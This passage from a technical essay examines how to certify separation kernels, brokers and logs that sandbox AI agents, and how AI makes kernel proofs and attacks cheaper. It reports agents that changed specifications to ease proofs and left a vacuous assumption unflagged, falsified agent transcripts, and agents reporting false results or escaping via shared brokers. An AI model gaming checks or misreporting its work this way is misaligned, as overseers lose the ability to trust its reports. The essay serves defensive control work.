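The processors that run large models are harder to evaluate because their designs are secret and their drivers are large. Thiergart and colleagues report that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on protected software on the main processor, and that commercial threat models for such chips exclude physical attacks. They also describe composition attacks, in which an attacker combines individually authorised operations to extract data. Current chips have no mechanism to prevent these attacks.

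For much agent work, the model can run on an accelerator outside the evaluated machine while an ordinary processor inside it runs the code the model writes. A flaw in the accelerator's driver could still expose the model's weights, but it would not by itself break the separation between sandboxes.

This doesn't help when agents run machine-learning experiments, as they do in AI companies' own research. In that case, the provider could give each job a whole accelerator, put the driver inside the job's partition, and use an I/O memory-management unit to restrict the accelerator's access to memory. A trusted component has to clear the accelerator's memory and restore its firmware to a known state before the provider reassigns it.

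The SL5 draft asks buyers to test a sample of accelerators to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory and that the chips reject unsigned firmware. Like the US profile's tests of bought-in hardware, these tests could miss a flaw inside the chip. Thiergart and colleagues note that new hardware security features take years to develop, so buyers need to press manufacturers early. Until manufacturers open their designs to evaluators, any certificate that includes an accelerator will be much weaker than one for a simple processor.

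### Certificates that lag behind patches

Owners of certified systems still have to choose between the patched version and the certified one, and Patel concludes that no vendor practice can fully remove this problem. Patel mentions two possible changes to the certification system, certifying the process that produces each version or certifying a smaller, more stable core, but neither has a workable form yet.

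The smaller core seems the better choice for agent sandboxes because most patches would be for the Linux systems and tools inside the partitions, which the certificate doesn't cover. Patches to the kernel or the processor's firmware would still reopen the certificate. For these, a scheme could tell owners to install the patch at once and give the vendor a fixed period to renew the evidence. Patel also suggests a command that reports whether a product is in its evaluated configuration. With attestation, a customer could check this remotely and see when a renewal was overdue.

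### An agent, a broker and a log

A separation kernel also does not judge what passes along an allowed route, as an example shows. A company's agents A and B maintain websites for two different customers. Each agent's code runs in its own partition. A broker holds the websites' passwords and controls a network card that connects only to the company's internal servers. The model runs on one of those servers, and its commands also come through the broker. A fourth partition keeps the log. The configuration allows these flows:

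```
agent A  →  broker           requests
agent B  →  broker           requests
broker   →  agent A          commands and replies
broker   →  agent B          commands and replies
broker   →  log              a copy of every message
broker   ↔  internal card    company servers
```

The machine has a second network card, connected to the internet, which none of these partitions should use. Suppose the kernel enforces the configuration perfectly. The table shows which failures that would exclude:

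| Failure | Does a perfect kernel exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Agent A reads the passwords from the broker's memory | Yes |
| Agent A changes past entries in the log | Yes |
| Agent A uses a network card directly | Yes |
| Agent A infers a password from cache timing | Only if the hardware lets the kernel close the channel |
| An engineer gives the broker the internet card by mistake | No |
| The broker passes a file from agent A to agent B | No |
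| Agent A takes over the broker through a bug | No, but past log entries stay safe |
| Agent A uses a permitted request to damage a website | No |
| Agent A reports false results, which the broker logs | No |

Anthropic's four incidents resulted from an internet connection that was open by mistake. If a separation kernel's configuration allowed such a connection, the kernel would enforce that entry like any other. A simple tool could catch the mistake before start-up by tracing the permitted connections and reporting a route from agent A through the broker to the internet card. But if someone plugged the internal card into the wrong network, the configuration would look correct, and only a test from inside the running machine would reveal the error.

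The file that travels from A to B reproduces OpenAI's problem with Artifactory. No arrow joins the two agents, but both exchange data with the broker. Intransitive noninterference allows A to influence B in this way, so a proof about the kernel would remain valid even if the broker copied every message across. To keep the agents apart, someone has to prove a second property, this time about the broker. Let a and b be the complete histories of requests from agents A and B. For every b, and for any two histories a and a′:

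```
reply_to_B(a, b)  =  reply_to_B(a′, b)
```

A's requests must not change what B receives. A shared store that downloads packages on request fails this test, because A's request can make a package available to B. A fixed, read-only collection of packages passes, as long as the broker's response times don't depend on A either.

The log is safe because the log partition copies each message into its own memory, which the broker cannot reach. If agent A takes over the broker, it can send false entries from then on but cannot rewrite earlier ones. The log also records the model's commands before the agent's partition receives them. Such a record would have helped METR's investigators, who found small falsifications in some of OpenAI's transcripts. Investigators would still have to rely mainly on the code's own reports to learn what it did inside its partition.

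The kernel therefore rules out several serious failures and limits the damage from others, but much of the risk remains in the broker. The broker needs its own evaluation, as the encryption program did in Rushby's device.

### AI makes proofs cheaper

The Muen proof took three to four person-years and covered a hand-written model of the kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel, in 102 days. Even if both worked on it full time, that is under seven person-months, including the time to develop the method. xv6 has 6,657 lines, about twice as many as Muen's kernel, and was not designed for verification.

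The proof also extends to a lower level of the system than the proofs for Muen and INTEGRITY-178B. It covers the compiled program running on a detailed model of RISC-V processors, with several cores, interrupts and direct memory access. It includes the assembly code that switches between processes, where a mistake such as overlooking a register would occur. Because the theorem is about the compiled program, errors in the compiler would not invalidate it.

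The work uncovered 13 bugs. One could let a process execute stale instructions left in a cache by an earlier process. Another was in the official RISC-V model, where one processor core could restore a page-table entry that another core had just removed. A separation kernel depends on such entries staying removed, and earlier proofs assumed that hardware descriptions of this kind were correct.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not prove noninterference, so a process might still observe another's activity. They also had to supervise the agents closely. Some agents changed a function's specification to make its proof easier. At one point the crash-recovery theorem was vacuous because it assumed that the machine restarted with a fresh disk each time. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document, but nobody noticed until the researchers asked whether the work was finished. An evaluator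 can leave the 1.6 million lines of proof to a checker, but still has to read the theorem and its assumptions.

The most useful result for certification may be that an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours each time xv6 was changed and recompiled. That removes one of the large tasks in maintaining a certificate, though the tests and the attack analysis would still need repeating.

AI's ability to write such proofs has improved quickly. In February 2026, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) presented a system that writes complete seL4 proofs and can help maintain them. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) described general models that recognised a proof from seL4 but misapplied a standard step in it. By September, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had finished a kernel with Claude Code, a commercial coding agent.

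It is less clear how well this will work on ordinary commercial code. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a RAND-funded project to find out, which aims to reduce the work from person-years to person-days. Timing is harder still. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists proofs for multicore processors and for time protection as work in progress. Proofs that take less work won't help where the hardware cannot close a timing channel.

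### AI makes attacks cheaper

The Common Criteria's manual for evaluators works out attack potential by adding points for each factor. A total of 25 or more is beyond "high", so a product can have such a weakness and still pass the strictest vulnerability analysis. Below 10 is "basic". Here is an invented attack, first by a human team and then by AI agents with one competent operator:

| Factor | Human team | AI agents |
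|---|---|---|
| Time | Five months: 15 | One week: 1 |
| Skill | Experts in several fields: 8 | One proficient person: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted documents: 3 | Restricted documents: 3 |
| Access and equipment | Easy to obtain: 0 | Easy to obtain: 0 |
| Total | 26, beyond high | 7, basic |

The weakness is the same in both columns. An evaluator might count the AI model as specialised equipment, which adds 4 points, but the total of 11 would still be far below "high". A rating that was accurate when the certificate was issued could therefore become badly wrong when the next model comes out, yet the German certificates for PikeOS last five years.

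The scale accounted poorly for new discoveries even before AI. Patel cites ROCA, a flaw in encryption key generation that researchers found in chips certified at high assurance levels. AI makes such discoveries more likely because it lets an attacker try many more ideas.

Evaluators can use the same tools, and they have an advantage if they start first and have the source code. At the $200 per attempt assumed in the previous section, ten thousand attempts would cost $2 million, which is comparable to the "millions of dollars" spent on the first certification of INTEGRITY-178B. Attacks on a kernel may cost more per attempt.

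A certificate could state which AI models attacked the product, what access they had and how much computing they used without success. Buyers would find this easier to interpret than "high attack potential", and they could see when it was out of date. Evaluators could repeat the test for each major new model. A small kernel has an advantage because its developer can prove that whole classes of bugs are absent, whereas better models will keep finding flaws in a system built on millions of lines of ordinary code.

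### Certifying the bottom layer or the whole service

A provider could seek a certificate for only a small fixed layer beneath its sandboxes, or have the whole service assessed. The first approach has a good precedent in software that cloud companies already use. *Formally Verified Memory Protection for a Commodity Multiprocessor Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) reorganises KVM, the part of Linux that Firecracker relies on, so that its security guarantees depend on a small core, and verifies only that core. With this approach, a provider could keep most of its existing software and still make an exact claim that evaluators could test.

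The NSA's 2011 objection to certifying kernels on their own also applies to AI infrastructure. A certificate for the bottom layer alone would have been accurate, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from communicating through Artifactory.

An assessment of the whole service could cover that mistake, but with weaker evidence. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, 2026) proposes interviews with the people involved, a chart of their responsibilities and a scale for rating how well they follow good practice. In early tests, this process found problems specific to each system. Another option is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that such a certificate is evidence of how a company governs its systems, and that checking what a particular system does is a separate task.

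A technical evaluation of the whole service would also have to include the model. Patel explains that the Common Criteria are poorly suited to this because their tests check a list of specified behaviours one by one, while a model's behaviour is learned and changes whenever its weights do.

The assessment is better divided into three parts. Evaluators would use proofs and in-depth penetration testing to certify the kernel, the start-up code and the program that loads and erases partitions, all on specified hardware. A tool would check each configuration for forbidden communication paths. Broader assessments would cover the staff, the monitoring and how operators decide what agents may do.

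The broker belongs with the kernel in the strictest part of the evaluation, which is practical only if the broker is small. A general package server like Artifactory has too many functions to examine at that depth. To get the certificate, a provider would have to replace it with something much simpler, such as a read-only collection of packages, and agents would lose some convenience.
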